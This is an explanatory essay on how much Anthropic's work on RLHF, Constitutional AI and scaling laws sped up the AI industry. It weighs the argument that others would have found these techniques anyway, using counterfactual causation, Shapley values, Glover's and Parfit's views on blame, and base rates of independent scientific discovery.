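# How much did Anthropic's research speed up the AI industry? Estimating what others would have found anyway

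## The claim that others would soon have found the same techniques

Anthropic is an American company that builds large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as its own Claude. Dario Amodei founded it in 2021 with six other researchers who had left OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. According to the essay *Two Anthropics* (2026), the founders reasoned that powerful AI was coming whether or not safety-minded laboratories took part, so such laboratories should be at the front, where competition over safety would lead rivals to improve their own. The company raised $124 million in May 2021, and its valuation had reached $380 billion by February 2026.

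Several of Anthropic's founders had already done influential work at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that ChatGPT descends from, and Jared Kaplan led the research on scaling laws described below. Anyone estimating Anthropic's effect on AI has to specify whether they include that earlier work, and people who dispute the effect disagree about whether to count it.

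### The three techniques

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text until it predicts the next word well. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully, so developers train it further. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write examples of good answers and developers train the model to imitate them.

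In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, usually called a reward model or preference model, to predict how much people will like an output. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The method is attractive because people can often judge what they could not easily demonstrate. Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues showed in 2017 that it worked on Atari games and simulated robots, and people had to give feedback on less than one per cent of the program's interactions with its environment.

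Human judgement is still slow and expensive. *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the model's ethics depend on crowdworkers who rate thousands of responses. In training from AI feedback, a model makes some or all of these judgements. Anthropic's version, *Constitutional AI* (2022), starts with a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to those principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, the developers train a preference model on its choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds much as it does with human feedback. Anthropic reported that the resulting assistant explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them, and that it needed far fewer human labels.

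A scaling law is more a forecast than a way of training. It is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its computing power. Researchers train a range of smaller models, plot their errors, fit a curve and extend it to models that nobody has yet built. The curve is usually a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. A company can therefore estimate how much a very expensive model will improve on earlier ones before paying for it. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of its future founding team worked out these laws in 2019, and the results helped to justify training GPT-3.

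### Dates, 2017 to 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano, Amodei and colleagues publish RLHF for games and simulated robots. |
| Mid-2017 | Christiano and Alec Radford try RLHF on a language model at OpenAI; the prototype does not look promising enough to enlarge. |
| 2018–2019 | Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI applies RLHF to language models and completes its first project in 2019, the year of GPT-2. |
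| January 2020 | Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI publish scaling laws for language models. |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to outside developers. |
| 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI at the start of the year; Amodei and six others found Anthropic. |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI publishes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic publishes its own RLHF work and trains the first Claude, which it does not yet release. |
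| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| December 2022 | Anthropic publishes Constitutional AI. |

RLHF and scaling laws came out of OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Of the three, only AI feedback in its constitutional form originated at Anthropic.

### Why a few months might matter

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. Anyone who believes both things will greatly value a year's delay, because it gives researchers another year to look for a solution. The company also believes that safety research needs large models, because some dangers and some remedies appear only in them. It acknowledged the risk in this approach and said it must avoid "a scenario in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of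 dangerous technologies".

RLHF and Constitutional AI are awkward cases for that resolution. Anthropic classes both as safety research but acknowledges that such techniques are often economically valuable. It has published both, though it generally withholds work aimed purely at making models more capable. It also described Constitutional AI as one of the first signs of AI speeding up AI research, because the technique reduced the need for human feedback. A company acting in good faith could therefore speed up the technology it fears by solving a safety problem that was also holding back a product.

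Whether Anthropic's research sped up the AI industry depends on what would have happened without it. If another group would have published the same thing six weeks later, the research sped up the industry by six weeks at most.

### The argument

The people who think the effect was small tend to give their reasons in pieces. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. The ideas behind RLHF, AI feedback and scaling laws were already public, or obvious to specialists, when Anthropic or its future founders developed them.
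2. Several other groups could have pursued those ideas, and would have.
3. Substitutes existed: had one of the techniques been missing, another would have done much the same job.
4. So the lead times were short. (A lead time is how much earlier a technique arrived than it would have in the counterfactual.)
5. Safety research is a small part of all the work that moves AI forward.
6. So the speed-up, the number of days by which the research brought forward AI progress as a whole, was small.

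Premises 1 and 2 depend on each other. An idea can be public for years without being tried at scale if nobody has both the money and the desire to try it. This is why premise 2 is worded as "would have", a claim about budgets and motives that is much harder to establish than "could have". Premise 3 doesn't depend on either. If supervised fine-tuning would have produced a chatbot nearly as good, little would have been lost even if no one had ever thought of RLHF.

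If a technique arrived two years early, step 4 fails for that technique, but premise 5 may still support the conclusion, because a large lead on a minor ingredient can amount to only a few days for the field as a whole. However, premise 5 has to be about safety research's share of progress, and people usually have in mind its share of researchers. The share of researchers can stand in for the share of progress only if safety researchers each contribute about as much to general progress as other researchers, or less.

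### Who holds which part

Much of this comes from Christiano, who led the early RLHF work at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic. In 2023 he defended his research from 2017 to 2020 against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He holds premise 2, arguing that RLHF was going to happen sooner or later and that the more it mattered commercially, the more *overdetermined* it became, meaning that several causes were each sufficient and removing one would not have prevented it. He also holds premise 3, arguing that imitating good answers works nearly as well and that cruder fixes can deal with many of the obvious faults. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded less because of RLHF than because it was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily reach, at a time when few of them had noticed how good the underlying models had become. For premise 5, he pointed out that safety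 researchers are few, are not trying to speed things up, and work in a field where adding people brings diminishing returns. He roughly estimates his personal effect at a matter of days.

His account gives much weaker support to premise 1. He recalled that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. So the idea was known, but it wasn't obviously worth pursuing, and the "obvious" half of the premise needs other evidence.

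Christiano also argued that if researchers held back techniques that make AI useful, people would underestimate AI for longer, and when they noticed, the field would move faster and more abruptly from a lower starting point. He thought this would cancel most of what the delay had gained. This argument does not bear on the size of the speed-up, because one could accept it and still believe that RLHF brought AI forward by a year.

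Christiano's critics replied that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too, so the research achieved little good or harm. Christiano answered that developing it early let people start sooner on the harder problems behind it. But the critics object precisely to RLHF arriving early, so his defence works only if the head start helped safety research more than it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano partly supported this when he remarked that so little work on reducing AI risk was going on in 2018 that losing a week of it was no great loss.

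None of this was about Anthropic. Christiano's defence covers OpenAI before Anthropic existed, does not discuss scaling laws, and mentions mixtures of human and AI feedback only as promising future work. Others have applied the same reasoning to Anthropic. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, predicted that some competitors would be delighted if the company announced that it was slowing down, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. One of Anthropic's first investors has argued that its founders could easily have raised money from ordinary venture capitalists, which would mean that the company, too, would have existed without that investor's money.

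Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, took a more divided view. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the company to help design Claude's character, judged that the good it was in a position to do outweighed its "marginal role" in shortening timelines and worsening the race, and felt worse when imagining the AI landscape without it. But Carlsmith granted that Anthropic's researchers had played "a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities in the past", and gave Amodei's work on the early GPT models as the example. Carlsmith did not estimate the size of the speed-up in either remark. The first is a judgement that the company does more good than harm, and the example in the second dates from before the company existed. Karnofsky, the investor and Carlsmith all had ties to Anthropic when they gave these opinions, which is a reason to want evidence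 that does not rest on their judgement, though it does not make them wrong.

### The case that the effect was large

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued the opposite in 2025. Ellen claims that the circle around Amodei acted from the start as "moderate accelerationists", first by scaling up GPT at OpenAI in the name of safety, and then by founding a safety-first competitor that in practice competed on capabilities. In Ellen's view, each of these shortened timelines so much that nothing else the group did could make up for it.

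Most of the evidence concerns scaling, and Ellen took much of it from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Amodei pressed OpenAI to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips at once. Researchers elsewhere considered a few dozen large-scale, and some colleagues wanted a more gradual approach. Competitors did not rush to do the same. Google had invented the transformer, the network design that GPT uses, and its head of research, Jeff Dean, urged the company to pool its computing power for one giant model, but its leaders declined until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for the technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. Ellen offers this evidence against the "would have" in premise 2. She guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

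That guess is about OpenAI, and much of OpenAI's staff never went to Anthropic. Ellen acknowledged that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling of these models and that Radford co-led the work with Amodei. Ellen also said the essay was not a balanced analysis. An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. Even a reader who accepts the whole story about scaling still has to decide how much credit the people who left deserve.

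The two sides disagree less about RLHF than they seem to. Ellen blames the technique for making GPT fit to sell, but also wrote that whichever company came first would probably have fine-tuned its models for much the same superficial safety, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. Ellen is using premise 2 to discount the benefits of RLHF, whereas Christiano used it to discount the harm.

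Another commentator argued that researchers can have an idea without investing much in it, and gave a later example. Researchers in many places had been trying out reinforcement learning on a model's written-out reasoning, but others invested heavily in the approach only after OpenAI released o1, a model trained that way. If that pattern is common, premise 1 could be true of all three techniques and the lead times could still be long.

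*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* presents the worry in its title as less convincing than another. The other worry is that so few laboratories aim at human-level general AI that one more makes the goal seem real to other companies and countries, and makes them afraid of missing out.

By 2026, the debate on safety researchers' forums had moved to whether the world would be better without Anthropic. One contributor assumed that the company had accelerated capabilities but denied that this settled the question, because without it OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have had the frontier to themselves. The contributor asked whether that world would have had as much testing of models for dangerous behaviour, as close a relationship with Britain's AI Security Institute, or the prospect of hundreds of billions of dollars for safety work, and gave "Uncertain" as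 a verdict. The question is whether Anthropic did good on balance, so a person could concede a large speed-up and still answer in its favour.

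## Deciding what to imagine away and what to measure

"Without Anthropic" can mean that one paper never appeared, that nobody founded the company in 2021, or that its founders never worked on AI. Ellen's case against Amodei and his circle rests mostly on GPT-3, which OpenAI trained before Anthropic existed, so it is about the founders' careers. Someone who replies that Constitutional AI made little difference is talking about one paper, so both could be right.

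### Paper, company or people

| Imagine away | RLHF | AI feedback | Scaling laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Constitutional AI paper | No change | Anthropic's published version disappears | No change |
| The company, from 2021 | The 2017 paper and InstructGPT remain; Anthropic's 2022 work disappears | Constitutional AI disappears, unless the founders develop it elsewhere | The January 2020 paper remains |
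| The founders' whole careers | OpenAI loses Amodei but keeps Christiano, Radford and Irving | Constitutional AI disappears | OpenAI loses Kaplan and Amodei, who worked on the 2020 paper |

Even the smallest of these removals is ambiguous. If Anthropic had developed Constitutional AI but not published it, rivals couldn't have copied the method, but Claude would have been the same. If Anthropic had never thought of it, Claude would also have been different.

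Removing the company raises the question of where its founders go. Had they stayed at OpenAI, they might have done much the same research there, and the absence of Anthropic might have slowed AI very little. Had they left the field, the loss would have been larger. An estimator who specifies only "no Anthropic" has left this open, and it could matter more than anything else in the estimate. (The same overlap of staff makes Anthropic poor evidence that an outsider would have developed RLHF.)

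Imagining away a person's whole career takes the most guesswork. Christiano recalls that when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with feedback generated by an algorithm, but that Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano had been writing about the approach since 2015, so the idea would have existed without Amodei. But we would have to guess whether the algorithmic version would have interested anyone, whether Christiano would have moved on to human feedback a few months later, and whom OpenAI would have hired in Amodei's place.

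The philosopher David Lewis imagined an event away by holding the past fixed until just before it, making a small change that stops it, and letting things run on from there (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). He ruled out "backtracking", which means reasoning from the missing event to what must have gone differently beforehand. It would be backtracking to argue that Anthropic could have failed to publish Constitutional AI only if it had run out of money, and that a bankrupt Anthropic would have released no Claude either. Under Lewis's rule, the estimator leaves the money and the staff in place and deletes only the work. The rule is easy to apply to a paper from December 2022 but much less helpful for seven careers, because every year between the deletion and the outcome adds more guesses.

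### The but-for test

The estimator also has to decide whether to measure lead time, credit or blame. Lead time is a number of months. A share of credit is the part of an achievement attributed to one of the people who produced it. Blame is a judgement about whether someone acted wrongly, and it depends partly on what they had reason to believe.

All three start from the but-for test: one event caused another if, but for the first, the second would not have happened. Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. To measure the size of an effect, one subtracts, as Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, does:

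effect of A = value of the world with A − value of the world without A

The test gives odd results when a backup is waiting. In a standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing the first fire, doesn't shoot. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin, so the test implies that the first assassin made no difference. Philosophers call this preemption. Lewis handled it by looking for a chain of events in which each depended on the one before. The bullet in flight depended on the first assassin, and by then the death depended on the bullet, because the second assassin had already given up.

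That solution fails if the backup keeps going, as rival laboratories usually do. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Even while Suzy's rock is in the air, whether the bottle breaks does not depend on it, because Billy's rock would break the bottle if hers did not. A laboratory that publishes a result six weeks before a rival is in Suzy's position, because the rival would have published it anyway.

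One possible repair is to treat the breaking of the bottle at that exact moment as a separate event, which would not have happened without Suzy. Lewis rejected this as a general policy because it makes almost anything a cause. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of the death. But an estimator of lead time wants to know about timing. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett says it is common sense that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. An early paper can move a date forward in the same way that the rain moved one back. Even if the world might have had the technique anyway, the paper can be the reason it arrived in March rather than September. So the but-for test is still sound for lead time, provided that the estimator applies it to the date of arrival.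 An estimator who asks only whether the technique would exist today may get the answer yes and wrongly record an effect of zero.

When two causes operate at the same moment and each is sufficient, removing either one doesn't change even the date of the outcome. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined two people shooting him simultaneously, when either shot would have been enough to kill him. Neither shooter makes any difference, though he would have lived if both had held their fire. Similarly, if rivals learned the same lesson from two Anthropic papers, removing either paper would change nothing, but removing both might change a great deal. Estimating the company's effect therefore requires removing all its work at once. Adding up the effects of separate papers gives a total that is too low when the papers duplicate one another and too high when they depend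 on one another.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from the mathematical theory of cooperation, divides a joint result without these gaps. Imagine the parties joining one at a time. Note how much each adds on arrival, repeat this for every possible order of joining, and take the average. For a party i among n parties,

φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(P + i) − v(P)]

where P is the set of parties that joined before i, and v is the value that a set of parties can produce without the rest.

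Two laboratories can have the same Shapley values in cases where their but-for effects differ. If a technique is worth 1 and either laboratory could develop it alone, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each joins first in half the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the technique needs both laboratories, the second to join adds the 1 instead, and each still has a Shapley value of 1/2. But each laboratory's but-for effect is 0 in the first case, because the other could develop the technique without it, and 1 in the second, because removing either one loses the technique.

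Real laboratories are usually somewhere in between. Suppose A publishes today, B would have published the same result in six months, and anyone else would have taken 24 months. Compared with a world with neither laboratory, A alone gains 24 months, B alone gains 18, and the two together gain 24. A's Shapley value is the average of the months it adds when it joins first (24) and second (6), which is 15. B's is the average of 18 and 0, which is 9.

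| Case | But-for effect of A | But-for effect of B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A today, B in 6 months, others in 24 | 6 months | 0 months | 15 months | 9 months |

In the last case, the question "How much did A speed things up?" has three defensible answers. A's lead time is 6 months, its share of the credit is 15 months, and the two laboratories together brought the technique forward by 24 months. Only the lead time belongs in an estimate of how much later AI would have advanced without A.

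Sempere argues for the Shapley value because the but-for test handles credit badly. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently around the same time, so each has a but-for effect of zero and neither gets credit. The Shapley value gives each half the credit. Sempere also imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, where the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the harm. The shares always add up to the total, and *Shapley values an introductory example* gives this as the method's most important advantage because it prevents people from counting the same achievement twice.

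Sempere goes further and recommends choosing actions by their Shapley value. Parfit's rescue missions are a strong objection to this. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to go, and a fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's Shapley value is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would save the miners anyway, so by joining them the fifth person lets ten people die. In a second mission, only four rescuers are available and all are needed, but one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. That rescuer's Shapley value for staying is twenty-five lives, which is less than fifty, yet fifty more people would die overall if the rescuer left. Choosing by Shapley value therefore gives the wrong answer in both missions, while the but-for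 test gives the right one.

Sempere has a counterexample. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15, or each can separately fund one worth 10. If both give to the joint project, each has a but-for effect of 15, because the project fails if either withdraws. Neither sees a reason to switch, so the world gets 15 when it could have had 20. The failure is real, but it is one of coordination. Once Bob has committed his money to the joint project, Alice does best to join him. They need to talk beforehand, and dividing the credit differently is a poor substitute for that.

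Shapley values also depend on who counts as a party. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates three million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government is a single party, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is instead ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although its work is the same. Anthropic's share would likewise depend on how AI laboratories are counted. In 2022 Google owned two, Google Brain and DeepMind. If any one laboratory could have produced some technique on its own, Anthropic's share is a third when the parties are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a quarter when Google's two laboratories count separately.

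How credit is split between a laboratory and its researchers matters even more for the years Anthropic's founders spent at OpenAI. Sempere considers an organisation with a job worth 100 to the world and several equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is about 8. Most of the credit for GPT-3 belongs to OpenAI if only OpenAI had the money and computers to train it and several people there could have led the work, but Amodei's share is much larger if his insistence on ten thousand chips was indispensable. Calculating Shapley values can't establish which of these descriptions is true.

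### Blame, and the excuse that someone else would have done it

People who say that others would have developed RLHF anyway are often answering an accusation, and moral philosophers have studied this excuse. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of the 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work but correctly points out that someone else would take the job. Glover observed that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since someone else could always be hired instead. The excuse is still hard to reject if only consequences matter.

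Glover separated the claim that an act makes *no* difference from the claim that it makes only a *small* one. In the argument about Anthropic, premise 2 (others would have done the work) is a claim of no difference, or almost none, and premise 5 (safety research is a small part of progress) is a claim of a small one. Glover was much less willing to accept a small difference as an excuse. In his example, a hundred bandits each take a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. If AI progress is also a matter of degree, then a paper that brings it forward by a day has an effect of one day, and the size of the field is no reason to round that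 down to zero.

*Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) summarises Glover's view: an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but acts that seem to make none often have further effects. The scientist who refuses the weapons job might do something more useful instead, and might make weapons work less respectable among colleagues. Glover was especially interested in spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others follow. For example, a small party that wins more votes looks more electable and so attracts more votes. These side effects are not always enough reason to refuse. Glover granted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. This exception applies less to a famous laboratory.

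In 1984 Parfit held that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. His two shooters both act wrongly for this reason. He limited the responsible group to the fewest people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, he noted, Fred Astaire would be one of the killers, since the victim would also have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. On this view, if three laboratories would each have developed a dangerous technique, none of them is excused by the other two.

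Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote of his appeal to group effects, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He now thought that a group can do worse than it could have done, but that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame. Philosophers still disagree about what Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls the problem of collective impact, in which enough people choosing differently would prevent a serious harm, yet no single choice seems to matter. An estimator can't wait for them to agree, but can avoid treating a short lead time as proof that a laboratory is blameless. A short lead time shows that one laboratory made little difference, but whether that laboratory shares the blame for what several did together depends on which of Parfit's two views is right.

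The same draft distinguishes the choice that turns out best from the choice that is right given what people knew, which is useful on either view. In its example, ten miners are all in one of two flooding shafts, with equal probability. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine for certain. The third gate is the right choice, although one of the other two would certainly save more. Decisions should be judged by what people had reason to believe, and in AI research the lead time they had reason to expect can differ greatly from the actual one. Suppose a researcher in 2017 thought there was an even chance that a rival was six months behind and an even chance that nobody would try for five years. The expected lead time was then 33 months. Even if a rival later proved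 to have been six months behind, the researcher's decision should be judged by the 33 months expected at the time.

### If the harm would have come anyway, so would the benefit

As Christiano's critics pointed out, the argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway discounts its safety benefits along with its harm. Suppose RLHF would have arrived L months later without the people who developed it. Suppose also that each month of earliness does *b* units of good, by helping safety research, and *h* units of harm, by hastening dangerous AI. The net effect is L × (*b* − *h*). Reducing L brings the total closer to zero but doesn't change whether it is positive or negative.

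One critic argued that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if not, because it made AI more capable. Christiano rejected both claims. "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," he replied, adding that the critic's reasoning would also make it neutral to scale up language models, since somebody would have done that too. He thinks that making things happen sooner is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. He also argued that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

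Another critic accused RLHF's defenders of changing their story, saying they had once justified the work partly by arguing that it might well not happen otherwise. Christiano answered that he had never believed this. He thought others would have done RLHF later, once it mattered commercially.

That answer gives him a better defence than the slogan does, because it implies two lead times. Suppose, for illustration, that companies would have started on RLHF only in 2022, when their products needed it, and would then have taken nine months. Safety researchers, who had the technique in 2017, would have gained more than five years, and products only nine months. The sum becomes (*b* × 5 years) − (*h* × 9 months), and the benefit can exceed the harm even if a month's lead for both does more harm than good. But the defence works only if early RLHF attracted little money and attention to AI before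 the products arrived, and if safety researchers used the extra years.

"In a different way" is a separate claim. Christiano thought it good to steer people towards RLHF, a clean, flexible method, and away from cruder ones, some of which would offer no way to change what the system is rewarded for. That benefit could last even after rivals catch up, because without the early work the field might have permanently settled on another method. He also thinks the cruder substitutes work nearly as well, but the two views can both be true if the difference matters more for safety research than for sales. If RLHF also makes products permanently better, the harm lasts too.

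### What to write down before looking at the data

An estimator who makes these choices after seeing the dates can reach almost any answer. For Constitutional AI, a specification written in advance might read:

1. **Removal.** From January 2022, Anthropic does no work on training from AI feedback, published or unpublished. Everything before that date stays as it was.
2. **Replacement.** The same staff remain at Anthropic and work on human feedback.
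3. **Arrival.** The technique arrives when someone publicly describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a model's judgements of its answers.
4. **Rivals.** A group counts as independent only if it had not learned of Anthropic's work and former Anthropic staff did not lead it.
5. **Measure.** The result is a lead time in months, given as a range. Any share of credit is a separate figure, with a list of the parties.
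6. **Benefits.** Safety benefits face the same counterfactual as harms. If their lead times differ, the estimator explains why.
7. **Blame.** Only evidence available to Anthropic before it published in December 2022 counts.

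## How often the same idea is found independently

Nobody can observe when a rival would have developed Constitutional AI, but people can check how often separate groups have reached the same result in the past. Famous cases make it look common. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both worked out natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents almost simultaneously. In 1922 Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 such "multiples". *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports 264 cases in the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 collection and 1,434 in Simonton's, which took a decade of searching by hand.

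A list of discoveries made independently more than once isn't enough to calculate how often this happens, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews research that counts those discoveries too.

### Rates of simultaneous discovery

In spring 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which is a more useful figure for a base rate. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, which makes the risk about 2.5% over a whole project.

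Hill and Stein had better data, from structural biology. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein deposit it in a shared database, which usually keeps it confidential until they publish, so Hill and Stein could identify cases where two teams had worked on the same protein before either could read the other's paper. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened with 2.9% of proteins. However, structural biologists know in advance which proteins are worth solving, while AI researchers had no list of techniques to invent.

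Painter and colleagues studied evolutionary medicine, where a new technical word often means that someone has borrowed an idea from another field. Of 3,488 new words that later papers adopted, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks the share introduced independently is closer to 2–3%.

The rate is far lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two groups applied for the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Even on the generous assumption that all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 involved true duplicates, Clancy finds a rate of only about 0.02% of successful applications. The figures differ partly because Hill and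 Stein counted teams working on closely related proteins, while an interference required two applications for substantively the same invention.

### From a yearly chance to a waiting time

These rates measure how often two groups are working on the same thing at once. An estimator of lead time wants to know how long the world would have waited if one of them had stopped. Clancy gets from one to the other by assuming that the chance of someone else publishing the idea stays the same every year. If that chance is p, then

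chance that nobody has found it after t years = (1 − p)^t

At 2% a year, 67% of abandoned ideas would still be undiscovered after 20 years, and at 3%, 54% would be. If the 2–3% is instead spread over a two-year project, the annual rate halves and 74–82% would still be undiscovered. On this evidence, if a typical paper had never been written, probably nobody else would have found the same idea within 20 years.

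However, a typical paper has little influence, and researchers compete much harder over ideas that they expect to matter. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before work began, and found that more teams pursued the promising ones. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that more than one team solved also earned more citations, 26 over five years against 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it remains undiscovered after 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that science would still make its major discoveries without any one discoverer, but would lose many of the smaller ones. The discoveries most likely to be lost are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards.

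An average rate can therefore be too high for ordinary ideas and too low for important ones. Suppose that nine ideas in ten are ordinary and have a 1% yearly chance of rediscovery, while the tenth is important and has a 20% chance. The average is 2.9%, close to the figure for proteins, but after 20 years 82% of the ordinary ideas would still not have been rediscovered, compared with only 1% of the important ones. To use a base rate for an AI technique, an estimator must first judge how important the technique looked to rivals at the time, because one that looks obviously valuable now may have looked minor then.

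### A worked case for AI laboratories

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that n laboratories are each trying to develop a technique, that each has a yearly chance p of succeeding, and that the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them are still without it after t years is (1 − p)^(n × t), and the average wait for the first success is

mean wait in years = 1 / (−n × ln(1 − p))

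where ln is the natural logarithm. With four laboratories and a 30% chance each, the mean wait is 0.7 years, or about 8 months. With only one such laboratory, it is 2.8 years.

| Independent laboratories | 10% a year each | 30% a year each | 50% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 years | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 4.7 years | 1.4 years | 8.7 months |
| 4 | 2.4 years | 8.4 months | 4.3 months |

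Individual waits vary widely around these averages. With four laboratories that each have a 30% chance per year of finding the idea, half of all waits would be under six months, but one in ten would be longer than 19 months.

If the yearly chance of finding the idea is constant, rivals who have already failed for three years are no closer than rivals who started yesterday. So when another laboratory publishes first, its expected lead over them equals the mean wait. In practice, the chance may rise as computers get cheaper and related results accumulate, or fall as researchers lose interest. Clancy considers both possible.

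The most important assumption is that the laboratories' decisions are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that all four dismiss the idea for the same reason and start work only five years later. The mean wait then rises from 8 months to a little over three years. Doubling the number of laboratories to eight would shorten it by only four months, because eight laboratories that share a mistaken belief wait as long as four. Christiano recalls a belief of this kind: before 2017, most researchers considered training on human evaluations impractical. An estimator who counts the companies that could have afforded the work, without asking whether they all had the same reason not to do it, will underestimate the lead time.

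### Evidence from physics and AI

Li and colleagues argue that breakthroughs are usually made more than once. They used a citation measure that is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the older work it built on, as if the paper had replaced that work. They counted high-scoring papers that had replaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 each recast Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

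Merton had expected the number of discoverers per discovery to follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a constant average rate. Discoveries with many finders would then be extremely rare. Li and colleagues examined 12,564 influential papers and found a long tail, with more such discoveries than the Poisson distribution predicts. They found the same shape in Merton's list, Simonton's list and the protein data. A long tail would be expected if a few ideas attract many researchers and most attract hardly any, so the finding supports Clancy's distinction.

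This is weaker evidence for their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable. Two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, and Merton and Simonton collected only cases of multiple discovery. One of their examples shows how hard it is to establish independence. They present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent proposers of the double helix in 1953, but James Watson and Francis Crick had used Franklin's unpublished X-ray data for their model.

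Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, looked for simultaneous discoveries in physics. They trained a model on the citation network to give each paper a "future vector", a list of numbers representing the later work that builds on it. Papers that announce the same discovery should have nearly the same future vector. One such pair dates from November 1974, when teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting simultaneously announced the same new particle. Kim and colleagues found 18,417 pairs of papers from the same year with closely matching vectors, and checked 80 papers that had more than 300 citations each. They classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread one finding over several publications, which left 34 of the 80 as independent discoveries.

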